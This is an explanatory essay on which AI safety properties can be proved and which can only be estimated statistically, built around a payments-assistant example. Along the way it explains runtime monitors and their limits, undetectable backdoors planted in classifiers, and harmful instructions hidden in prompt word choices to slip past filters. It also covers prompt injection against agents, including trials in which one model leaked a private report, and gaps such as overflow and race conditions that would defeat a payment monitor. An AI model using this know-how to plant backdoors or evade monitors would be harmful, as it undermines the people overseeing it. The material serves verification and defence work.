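# Which Safety Properties of AI Systems Can Be Certified and Which Can Only Be Estimated

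## What it means to certify a property and what it means to estimate one

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system will not do some harmful thing, or will do it only rarely. Engineers certify the claim when they show that it holds for every case in a stated set under stated assumptions, either by proof or by a calculation that never yields a false confirmation. They estimate it when they observe a sample of the system's behaviour and infer how often the harm occurs across some population of uses. The distinction is older than modern AI. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in the early 1970s that testing can show that a program has errors but not that it has none, and the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cited the remark in arguing that critical software needs analysis as well as tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI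 Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, current methods of proof and quantitative bounding cannot support strong assurances about how the most capable AI systems behave.

Many of these systems contain a large language model, a program that learns to generate, translate or summarise text from a great deal of text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that pursues goals by using tools and acting on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An agent acts through tool calls, in which the model outputs a tool's name and arguments, such as "send payment" with a recipient and a sum, and ordinary software carries out the request. Agents are vulnerable to prompt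 injection, in which the model reads text in a web page, email or document that causes it to act against its user's instructions. One precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

### A payments assistant

Consider an agent in a company's accounts department. It reads invoices, some of them scanned images, and passes the images to a fraud classifier, a small neural network that labels each one genuine or suspect. It answers questions from the staff, and it can send payments through the company's bank. Its owner wants five things of it:

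1. Its payments in one day never exceed a limit, say €10,000.
2. The text of an invoice never decides who is paid. An invoice may contain a new account number or a plea to redirect the money, and the payee stays the same.
3. The fraud classifier gives the same answer when an invoice image changes slightly, whether from dust on the scanner or from someone's deliberate alteration of a few pixels.
4. The assistant does not mislead its user.
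5. Its payments serve the user's real interests.

Some of these wishes can be stated more precisely than others. The payment limit can be written as a sum and a comparison. Misleading someone is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal, and applying that definition requires knowing what the user believes and what goal the system pursues. "Real interests" has no agreed definition.

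### Runs, properties and specifications

A run is one complete sequence of a system's inputs, actions and outputs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave runs their standard mathematical form, an infinite sequence of states in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is then a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

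Some properties forbid a "bad thing", and Alpern and Schneider call these safety properties. Their definition requires that a violation happen at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some number i such that

σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a beginning a bad prefix. Suppose the assistant sends €4,000, then €5,000, then €2,000 on the same day. The bad prefix ends with the third payment. A refund an hour later may console the owner, but the day's payments have still exceeded €10,000.

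No finite stretch of a run can refute "every approved invoice eventually gets paid", because however long the supplier has waited, the money may still arrive tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, and they proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Pay each approved invoice exactly once", for example, combines never paying twice, which is safety, with eventually paying, which is liveness. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property: "paid within 30 days" is refuted if an invoice is still unpaid on day 31. The split is useful because the two parts call for different proofs. For safety, the prover looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break.

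Writers on AI often use "safety" more loosely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. A rate is also not a property of runs in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no single run can satisfy or violate it. One can ask whether an assistant misled its user in a single conversation, but "it misleads users in fewer than one conversation in a thousand" describes a population of conversations.

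A safety property can be proved or measured only after someone has written a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. The National Research Council separates the specification, which concerns signals at the software's boundary, from the requirement, which concerns the world outside. Its example is the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The requirement was that the software disable reverse thrust only in the air. The specification was to disable reverse thrust unless both the left and the right landing gear were compressed. In heavy winds the aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and two other crew members and 51 passengers were seriously injured. (The official report blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, though its recommendations noted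 the software's deficiencies.) The software met its specification, but the specification relied on the assumption that an aircraft whose landing gear is not compressed must be airborne, which was false in this landing.

The payments assistant has the same gap. Its owner wants to lose no more than €10,000 on a bad day, but the software can only add up the transfers it records. A second bank account, a payment in dollars or a disagreement about when the day ends would be enough to make the software's total differ from what the owner lost that day.

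### Two forms of claim

| | Certified claim | Estimated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Form | For every input in set X, under assumptions A, property P holds. | With confidence 1 − α, the failure probability over population D is at most ε. |
| The payment limit in this form | For every sequence of payment requests, provided that all payments pass through the checking code and its clock is right, the day's total stays within €10,000. | With 95% confidence, the total exceeds €10,000 on at most 1 in 100 days like those of last year. |
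| One observed failure | Refutes the claim, or shows that an assumption was false. | May be consistent with the claim. |

The failure probability is the chance that a use drawn at random from the population D ends in failure. Many properties, including the payment limit, can be stated in either column. A claim written in the certified form is not certified until someone proves it.

Certificates and estimates are both conditional. A proof about the checking code is worth little if an employee, or the assistant itself, can reach the bank another way. Similarly, an estimate depends on the population it was drawn from. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars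 and start driving more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. The National Research Council gives an industrial example of a protection system that may fail once in a thousand demands, assuming it faces at most ten demands a year. At ten demands a year it fails about once a century, but at 200 it fails about once every five years.

The difference between certifying a property for every case and estimating it for a random case is greatest when somebody is choosing the cases. Suppose the assistant mishandles one invoice in 10,000. That may be tolerable for a company with ordinary suppliers. But a fraudster who discovers what kind of invoice causes the failure can send one every morning. The estimate of one in 10,000 is still accurate for the population the testers sampled, but it has no bearing on the company's losses. A certified claim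 covers the fraudster's invoice too, provided that it lies in X. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had evaluated over several months and whose safety precautions users circumvented within a day. However, a certificate for X gives no information about an input just outside it, whereas a broad sample draws on its whole population.

Testing can sometimes certify a property, not just estimate it. The National Research Council notes that if testers can try every possible input, testing becomes tantamount to proof. Usually there are too many inputs to try. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible outputs of a model as |V|^L, where V is the vocabulary of text fragments and L is the length of the output. With 50,000 fragments and an output only 100 fragments long, there are about 10^470 possibilities. Testers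 also cannot safely reason from the outputs they have seen to neighbouring ones. A bridge that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will carry 15, because physical behaviour varies continuously with load. Software lacks this continuity, so changing a single character can send it down a different path.

### Statistical certificates

Suppose auditors read 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find three misleading ones. They can estimate that about 0.3% of its answers are misleading. A statistical certificate is stronger because it gives a bound, derived from the sample by a method with a proven error rate. *Lumos* (2025), a work on certifying language-model systems, describes the usual procedure. The tester draws N prompts independently from one fixed distribution, counts the k satisfactory responses, and uses N and k to compute an interval for the true rate of satisfactory responses, commonly by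 the Clopper–Pearson method. At 95% confidence, the interval misses the true rate in at most one sample out of 20.

This places the statistical certificate between the two forms. The theorem about the method covers every case, since it holds whatever the true rate is, but the conclusion about the assistant covers only a random prompt. A tester with one sample cannot know whether it is the one in 20 that gives a wrong bound. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tests such certificates in a small grid world where the true probability of entering a forbidden zone can be computed. The researchers drew 100 separate sets of logs, computed a certificate from each and compared it with the true probability. Their method allowed for an error in 5% of the draws, but all 100 bounds held. The bounds were also conservative.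 With 12,000 logged episodes per set, the certified probability was about 0.074 and the true one about 0.008.

One paper can contain both kinds of guarantee. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, calculates bounds for one prompt at a time without sampling. To reach a conclusion about a whole distribution of adversarial prompts, it adds a statistical analysis of 300 sampled prompts per task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models. Raising the confidence to 99% lowered each model's figure by one to two percentage points. Readers who see only the word "certified" can easily miss which parts of a result are statistical. *SoK* (2020), a survey of robustness certificates for neural networks, evaluates deterministic and probabilistic certificates separately because they "have different semantics".

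More data does not remove the conditions attached to a bound. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, and warns against reading them as unconditional safety claims. The bounds depend on assumptions about how the task works and whether test results carry over to the real world, and audits do not test those assumptions.

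### Soundness and the trusted base

A method is sound if every property it certifies holds, even if it leaves some cases undecided. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a certification method as a list of agents that are all safe on a given input, where a program can generate the list. The list may omit safe agents, and even an empty list qualifies, so a method can be sound without being useful.

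Sound calculations with probabilities err on the cautious side too. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor outside the model that checks each tool call and can block it. In one example, the monitor must stop an agent from sending out text that depends on any message about a certain company. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of concerning the company and another 0.25. A monitor that judges each message separately against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. The probability that at least one of them concerns the company is about 0.59 if the two events are independent, and 0.70 if they never occur together. A sound upper bound that assumes nothing about the correlation therefore cannot be lower than 0.70, and a monitor that uses it blocks the call. Such a monitor will sometimes block a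 harmless call, but it will not let through one whose true risk, given the classifier's figures, exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier's figures are right, which is a large assumption. The hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold are called its trusted base. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state that theirs assumes an attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor, alter the policy, or change how often the classifiers and other tools fail. They take the last assumption as given, and the failure rates themselves come from tests on sample data, so the calculation is sound but its inputs are estimates.

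A small trusted base is easier to check than a large one, but keeping it small takes work. The National Research Council asks developers for an independence argument, which shows that only certain components can affect the property in question. The choice of programming language can make that argument fail. In C, a program can treat an arbitrary number as a memory address, so a module that formats invoices might overwrite the running total of payments, and the reviewer has to count it as relevant to the limit. For the payments assistant, the largest question about the trusted base is whether it includes the language model. The model and its weights are part of the trusted base unless the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs.

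The National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one whose evidence must be re-examined, because even a local change can affect parts that nobody edited.

### Certification as approval

In ordinary speech, to certify a product is to approve it. An authority inspects an aircraft, a car or a piece of industrial equipment against a standard and issues a document. The decision can rest on proofs, test statistics, an inspection of how the developer works, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Approval does not by itself show that a property holds in every case. Some schemes prescribe more burdensome development procedures for higher "safety integrity levels" and imply that the highest level yields less than one failure per billion hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous operation. The National Research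 Council wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

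## Theorems on what a monitor can enforce and what no procedure can decide

The owner of the payments assistant can put a monitor between the assistant and the bank. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a run step by step and can intervene only by halting the system before it takes a forbidden step. Firewalls and operating system file permissions work roughly this way. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

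### Monitors that can only halt

Suppose the monitor uses some test p to accept or reject runs. Its situation puts three conditions on p:

1. The monitor observes one run at a time, so p must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If p rejects a beginning α, the monitor must halt there, because the run might end at that point. So p must also reject αβ for every continuation β, including those that would have put matters right.
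3. The monitor must act after finitely many steps. If p rejects a run σ, it must already reject some beginning σᵢ.

Together, these mean that whenever p rejects σ, it rejects some σᵢ and therefore every σᵢβ. This is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, with σᵢ as the bad prefix.

The payment limit passes the test. The monitor keeps the day's total s and lets a payment v through only if s + v ≤ 10,000. After payments of €4,000 and €5,000, it refuses the €2,000 payment, so the bad prefix never occurs. "Every invoice is eventually answered" fails the test because it is a liveness property. The monitor should never halt the system to enforce it, since halting would only leave the outstanding invoices unanswered. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but a seller who then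 does nothing breaks no rule that the monitor can enforce.

The converse does not hold, because there are some safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor would have to stop time to prevent it. A requirement to pay an invoice within 30 days has the same problem, since halting the assistant on day 30 does not pay the invoice.

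The theorem also assumes that the monitor can observe and prevent every relevant step, and that the monitored system cannot tamper with it. Observing every step is difficult because a program may have several ways to send a message, and the monitor's designer has to find them all.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. Its running example is also an assistant that handles email and payments. Enforcing a daily cap per recipient requires one counter for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent cannot alter. A second rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. This is also a safety property, but the monitor must rely on a fallible classifier to detect personal data. The monitor can then enforce "never send a message that the classifier flags" without exception, but how much personal data still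 gets out depends on the classifier's error rate, which must be estimated.

### Monitors that can edit

Real monitors often do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It holds each payment until the assistant issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the monitor never releases the payment. Ray shows that a monitor which must allow or refuse each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it may disrupt a run that would have complied.

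Ligatti and colleagues show that editing monitors can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments do. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. For example, an editing monitor could ensure that every invoice gets an answer by sending a standard letter itself. This would meet the specification, but the letter probably wouldn't be the answer the supplier wanted.

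### Secrecy and averages

Some requirements concern several runs together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives them a general form. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. The system has an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P, which one can check run by run. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the system has it if T ∈ H, so H can specify how runs must relate to one another.

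Secrecy is the standard example. Suppose the assistant knows that the company is about to be sold, and it answers "no" when a supplier asks whether the next payment will be late. Whether this gives away the sale depends on what the assistant would have answered if there were no sale. A monitor can't make that comparison because it sees only the actual conversation, and the other answer belongs to a different run. The owner's requirement that an invoice's text never decide who is paid has the same form, called noninterference, because checking it means comparing runs in which the invoices differ.

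Under some definitions of secrecy, two runs are enough to expose a leak if they look the same to an outsider at the start and differ later. Clarkson and Schneider show that one can prove this kind of secrecy by running the system alongside a copy of itself. A pair of runs of the original is a single run of the doubled system, so secrecy becomes a safety property of that system.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file", but this also stops harmless messages. Removing some of a system's possible runs can also destroy secrecy, although it never violates a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. If a designer removes the first two options, the system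 always outputs the secret.

Requirements on averages are harder to refute than secrecy requirements. No finite set of runs can contradict the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second, because enough quick runs could still bring the mean down. The same holds for the claim that an assistant misleads users in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A hundred misleading conversations in a row would be strong evidence against that claim, but they would not contradict it.

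Whether a monitor can enforce "does not mislead its user" depends on how the requirement is specified. "Never state a balance that differs from the ledger" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by checking the ledger, but it covers only a small share of the ways a system can mislead. If the requirement allows false statements that are promptly corrected, a false statement is no longer a bad prefix, and a halting monitor cannot enforce the requirement exactly. Bengio and colleagues' definition of deception is even harder to enforce, because it depends on the user's beliefs, which the run does not record, and requires that the system induce false ones systematically, which is a pattern across many runs. A monitor can block answers that a classifier judges misleading, but the owner then has another error rate to estimate.

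### Rice's theorem

A monitor acts while the system runs. It would be better to know beforehand, from the program's text, that nothing will go wrong, but Rice's theorem limits how far this is possible. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Rice's original version concerns the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves the theorem for the actions that programs perform, which is the version that matters for agents.

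To prove this, suppose a procedure D could tell, for every program, whether it will ever overpay. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program: "Run M on w without doing anything else. If M finishes, pay €20,000." The new program overpays exactly when M finishes on w, so we could use D to tell whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this. If one existed, we could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "finishes" and stopping if it is "loops", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

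Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. It passes all test runs of up to a million steps. Pérez-Acle also points out that if a program ever breaks a prohibition, running it long enough will show this, but no method of checking evidence can confirm compliance for every program that complies.

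### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must be right about every program. A particular program can still be proved safe, as with the verified operating-system kernel that Amer and colleagues cite. No procedure can always tell from a program's text whether the program will overpay, but the payment monitor still stops every overpayment and nothing else, because it only has to recognise a payment when the program attempts one. This works as long as the monitor can observe and stop the harmful act. If the harm lies in handing over a text, such as code that another machine will run, the monitor has to judge the text in advance, and the theorem applies again.

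*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* concludes that agent safety cannot be verified, but its corollary rules out only a guardrail that blocks all dangerous programs and no harmless ones. The corollary still allows a guardrail that blocks all dangerous programs along with some harmless ones.

A guard can have a low error rate even when the property it checks is undecidable. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and rarely blocks anything permitted. Some finite set of outputs carries nearly all the probability, so the guard can pass the permitted members of that set and block everything else. However, no single algorithm can construct such a guard for every such set.

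For a fixed neural network with bounded input and output, the question is decidable. There are finitely many inputs and each calculation ends, so one could try them all. In practice, there are far too many possible texts to test, even at modest lengths. Verifying common kinds of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Pérez-Acle proves a related result about programs with a time limit of T steps. Running the program for T steps settles whether it misbehaves within the limit, but any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some program. The proof again uses a program that applies the checker to itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

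Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built in this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right, while the other seven were wrong at every limit. Random programs were much easier to check. About 1.6% of 2.2 million performed the forbidden operation. An eight-step test missed 30% of these among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none. The random programs were small and unlike the code an agent writes, so the rates do not apply to agents' code. But they suggest that the difficulty comes mostly from programs written to defeat the checker.

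Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe AI, replies to those who cite the halting problem that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Pérez-Acle formalizes this idea. If O is the set of programs a gatekeeper must admit and P is the set of safe programs, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only the programs it can prove safe.

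The drawback is that A excludes some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive count of tiny machines, a crude rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 72% of the safe machines with three states and 47% of those with five.

Omohundro's reply is convincing for the software, cryptography and hardware he mainly has in mind, which must withstand attack by AI systems. It is weaker where nobody can write the specification. One critic of his proposal observed that a proof can show that a program never drives two motors in opposite directions. It is far less clear how to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server through a series of ordinary requests. A language model poses a further problem because its weights come from training, and nobody arranged them to make a proof easy.

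### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography gives limits of another kind, which concern problems that a computer could solve in principle but, as far as anyone knows, not in a reasonable time.

Suppose the company hires a contractor to train its fraud classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest contractor could keep a secret key that lets them slightly alter any invoice image to get whichever answer they want from the classifier.

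Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input and changes its output if it finds one. If forging signatures is infeasible, a user who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee does not apply to someone who inspects the weights.

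The second result does cover inspection, but for much simpler models. In one case, the network's first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the rest of the network. The contractor uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. If a certain lattice problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and training data. A similar result holds for random networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

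In a backdoored network, every input has a small alteration that changes the answer, so a sound method can never certify the network as robust to such alterations. An efficient sound method that often certified honest networks of the same kind would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Efficient certification therefore fails for these networks even when the contractor is honest.

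This does not mean that any network now in use has a backdoor, or that no network can be certified. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof for inspected weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Pre-trained models do not fit that description.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports another weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out, in one of the 2022 constructions. Someone without the key could efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. The paper's own construction extends to deep networks and gives the key's owner an advantage that is provably large under standard cryptographic assumptions. The honest and backdoored networks are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell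 them apart. The result requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. Unlike the usual attack, this one uses the key to produce pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output.

A client may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which works if the client knows how large the contractor's alterations can be, but a contractor who knows about the noise can plan for it. The client can also supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the training ran correctly. This helps when the client is buying only computing power, but much less when the contractor also decides how to train.

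### Filters weaker than the model they screen

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, apply cryptography to filters that screen a model's prompts. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it has no access to the model's weights when in use, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve by any method.

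An attacker can put a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and encode the puzzle in the arbitrary word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to recover and solve the puzzle, but a weaker filter does not. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, but the owner of such a filter would have to ask whether the filter itself is safe.

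The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any deployed model recovers puzzles from word choices and obeys them. The researchers concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but still conclude that safety cannot come from external filters alone. The proof supports the narrower claim that no fast filter without access to the weights can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that combine limited filters with training that makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible.

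Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output. This one holds even if the filter is slower than the model, but only when the harmfulness of an answer is hard to judge. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmfulness is easy to judge. The payment limit is one of the easy cases, because the resulting transfer request must include an amount, whatever instruction the prompt conceals.

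## Proofs about the software that confines a model

The monitor between the payments assistant and the bank is an ordinary program. It is far smaller than the model, and its developers can design it to make a proof easy. If the proof covers every possible model output, the guarantee holds even when an attacker controls the model through prompt injection.

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three demands on it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force:

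1. Every action that the rules cover passes through the monitor.
2. The program under control cannot tamper with the monitor.
3. The monitor is small enough to verify.

Agents make the first demand harder to meet. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that one action by an agent can affect several tools, other agents and outside services. For example, an assistant prepares a report from company records and emails it to a recipient. If it uses an online service to process the records, it discloses them to that service before sending the email. A monitor that checks only outgoing email would miss this disclosure.

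### A proof of the payment limit

Let L be the limit of €10,000. Let s be the monitor's counter of the euros it has approved today, and p the sum that the bank has paid out today at the assistant's request. Both start each day at zero. When the assistant requests a payment of v euros, the monitor applies one rule:

- If v > 0 and v ≤ L − s, add v to s and then send the payment to the bank.
- Otherwise, refuse.

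The invariant is p ≤ s ≤ L. It holds at the start of the day, when p and s are both zero. A refusal changes neither number. An approval raises s to s + v, which the test has shown to be at most L. The bank then pays v, or nothing if the transfer fails, so p is still no greater than s. Since no step can break the invariant, it holds throughout every run, and the day's payments never exceed L. The model's output appears in this argument only as the number v, and the argument works for any v.

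Small details of the rule matter. Without the condition v > 0, a request to pay −€5,000 would lower the counter and make room for more payments. The test s + v ≤ L is mathematically equivalent to v ≤ L − s, but it can give the wrong answer on a computer that stores amounts in cents as signed 32-bit integers. If s is €9,000 and the assistant asks for €21.47 million, the sum is too large for the format, wraps round to a negative number and passes the test.

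The proof also relies on several assumptions about the monitor's surroundings:

- The assistant has no other route to the bank, such as a password of its own.
- The assistant cannot change the monitor's code, counter or clock, and the counter survives a restart.
- The monitor handles one request at a time. If two requests for €1,000 both read s = 9,000 before either updates it, both pass and the total reaches €11,000.
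- The bank pays the requested amount in euros, once, and on the day of approval.
- The compiler, operating system and hardware run the monitor as written.

### The seL4 kernel

The assumptions about tampering and the operating system depend largely on the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps one program from overwriting another's memory. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Its developers wrote their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

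The seL4 project has proved that its kernel's C code does what its specification describes. For some configurations, it has also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, and that the kernel enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that no program can modify data without authorisation, which is what the payment monitor needs. If the monitor and the assistant run as separate components, and the assistant has no write access to the monitor's memory, the assistant cannot alter the counter. The theorem applies only to systems set up in this way. In some configurations, a verified program can set up the system from a written description.

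Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes the kernel as it was in 2009, when the first proof was completed. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long. Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years, including much new research and many new tools, and the team expected a second attempt to take less than ten. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification effort began, and verification found another 144.

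seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the limits of the proofs. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware all work correctly. They also assume that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take.

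According to seL4, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified configurations, such as the one for several processor cores. In verified configurations, they also found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The comparison comes from the project itself, but it suggests that the proofs removed the defects they covered and that the remaining risk lies in the assumptions.

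### Cedar and the rules a monitor applies

A verified kernel can protect a monitor from tampering, but the monitor must also apply its rules correctly. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing authorisation rules, such as "members of the accounts department may approve invoices under €5,000". In a 2024 paper, its designers, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, described the language and a model of it they had built in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. They used the model to prove that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides every rule permitting it. They also proved that rules accepted by Cedar's validator cannot cause most kinds of error when they run.

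The engine that customers use is written in Rust, not Lean, so the developers feed the same randomly generated rules and requests to both versions and compare the answers. The properties of the Lean model are certified, but its agreement with the Rust engine is estimated.

### Agenra

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, avoid this gap for the core of their monitor by running the Lean code itself. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Before the task begins, the application installs rules that state how confidential each source is, which directory supplies Alice's address and how many times the agent may send. A proposed call then goes through four steps:

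1. The agent names the stored values it wants to use, such as the summary and the address.
2. Python code translates the call and passes it to the Lean core.
3. The core retrieves the values and checks the recipient, the confidentiality of the text and the remaining quota. Two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, must both allow the call.
4. The core returns Allow, Deny or Pause. Pause blocks the call while a requirement is outstanding. After Allow, the core charges the quota, and only then does the Python code run the tool.

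A failed send still uses up quota, just as a failed transfer still counts towards s in the payment proof. Shivakumar and colleagues prove by the same kind of induction that no counter ever exceeds its quota. Their quotas limit only the number of actions, but a rule can also restrict an argument, such as a payment's amount, to a range. A quota of ten payments of at most €1,000 each would therefore limit a task to €10,000.

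The proofs do not cover the Python translation, the Lean compiler or the behaviour of the tools. The monitor also relies on Python to keep the agent away from the monitor's internal objects, and Python cannot do this if the agent can run arbitrary code in the same process. A deployment would need a separate barrier, such as a kernel, to meet Anderson's second demand.

Much of the work concerns changes to the rules, which can have surprising effects when permissions can be used only a limited number of times. Suppose the payments assistant may pay supplier B once under its first permission and supplier A once under its second. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. The monitor always uses the first permission that fits, so if the assistant pays A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer pay B, as the old rules allowed. It can instead pay A a second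 time, which the old rules forbade.

Agenra checks whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. The researchers tested it on 51 changes they wrote. It certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. Each check typically took about a tenth of a second. A change that passes can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second send.

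For changes that the checks cannot certify, Agenra can search all sequences of calls up to a chosen length. In the report example, searching up to six events took 0.8 seconds and searching up to eight took 154 seconds, so the search is practical only for short tasks.

The researchers also ran trials with live models, comparing Agenra against a simple guard they had written by hand and against no guard at all. Without a guard, the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs under a fixed set of attacks, and the model Hermes sent it in one of 20. Neither model sent it with either guard. The attacks still disrupted the work, and Qwen completed only five of its 20 tasks with or without a guard. In trials on the software platform GitHub with three configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show any benefit from a guard.

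The handwritten guard did as well as the one with the verified core. But twenty runs are too few to distinguish a verified monitor from a carefully written unverified one, because a rare coding error might never appear in them. The proofs rule out such errors in the code they cover.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) splits the decision between two components. The agent asks a policy engine for permission and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. The engine grants permission only if the tool is in its catalogue, the rules allow that purpose, and the agent already holds any prerequisite permissions. It also refuses combinations that the rules forbid, and protected arguments, such as a payee, that come only from untrusted text. If every check passes, the engine issues a digitally signed token for that action. In the sample banking rules, a token for sending money lasts 30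 seconds and works for one call. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

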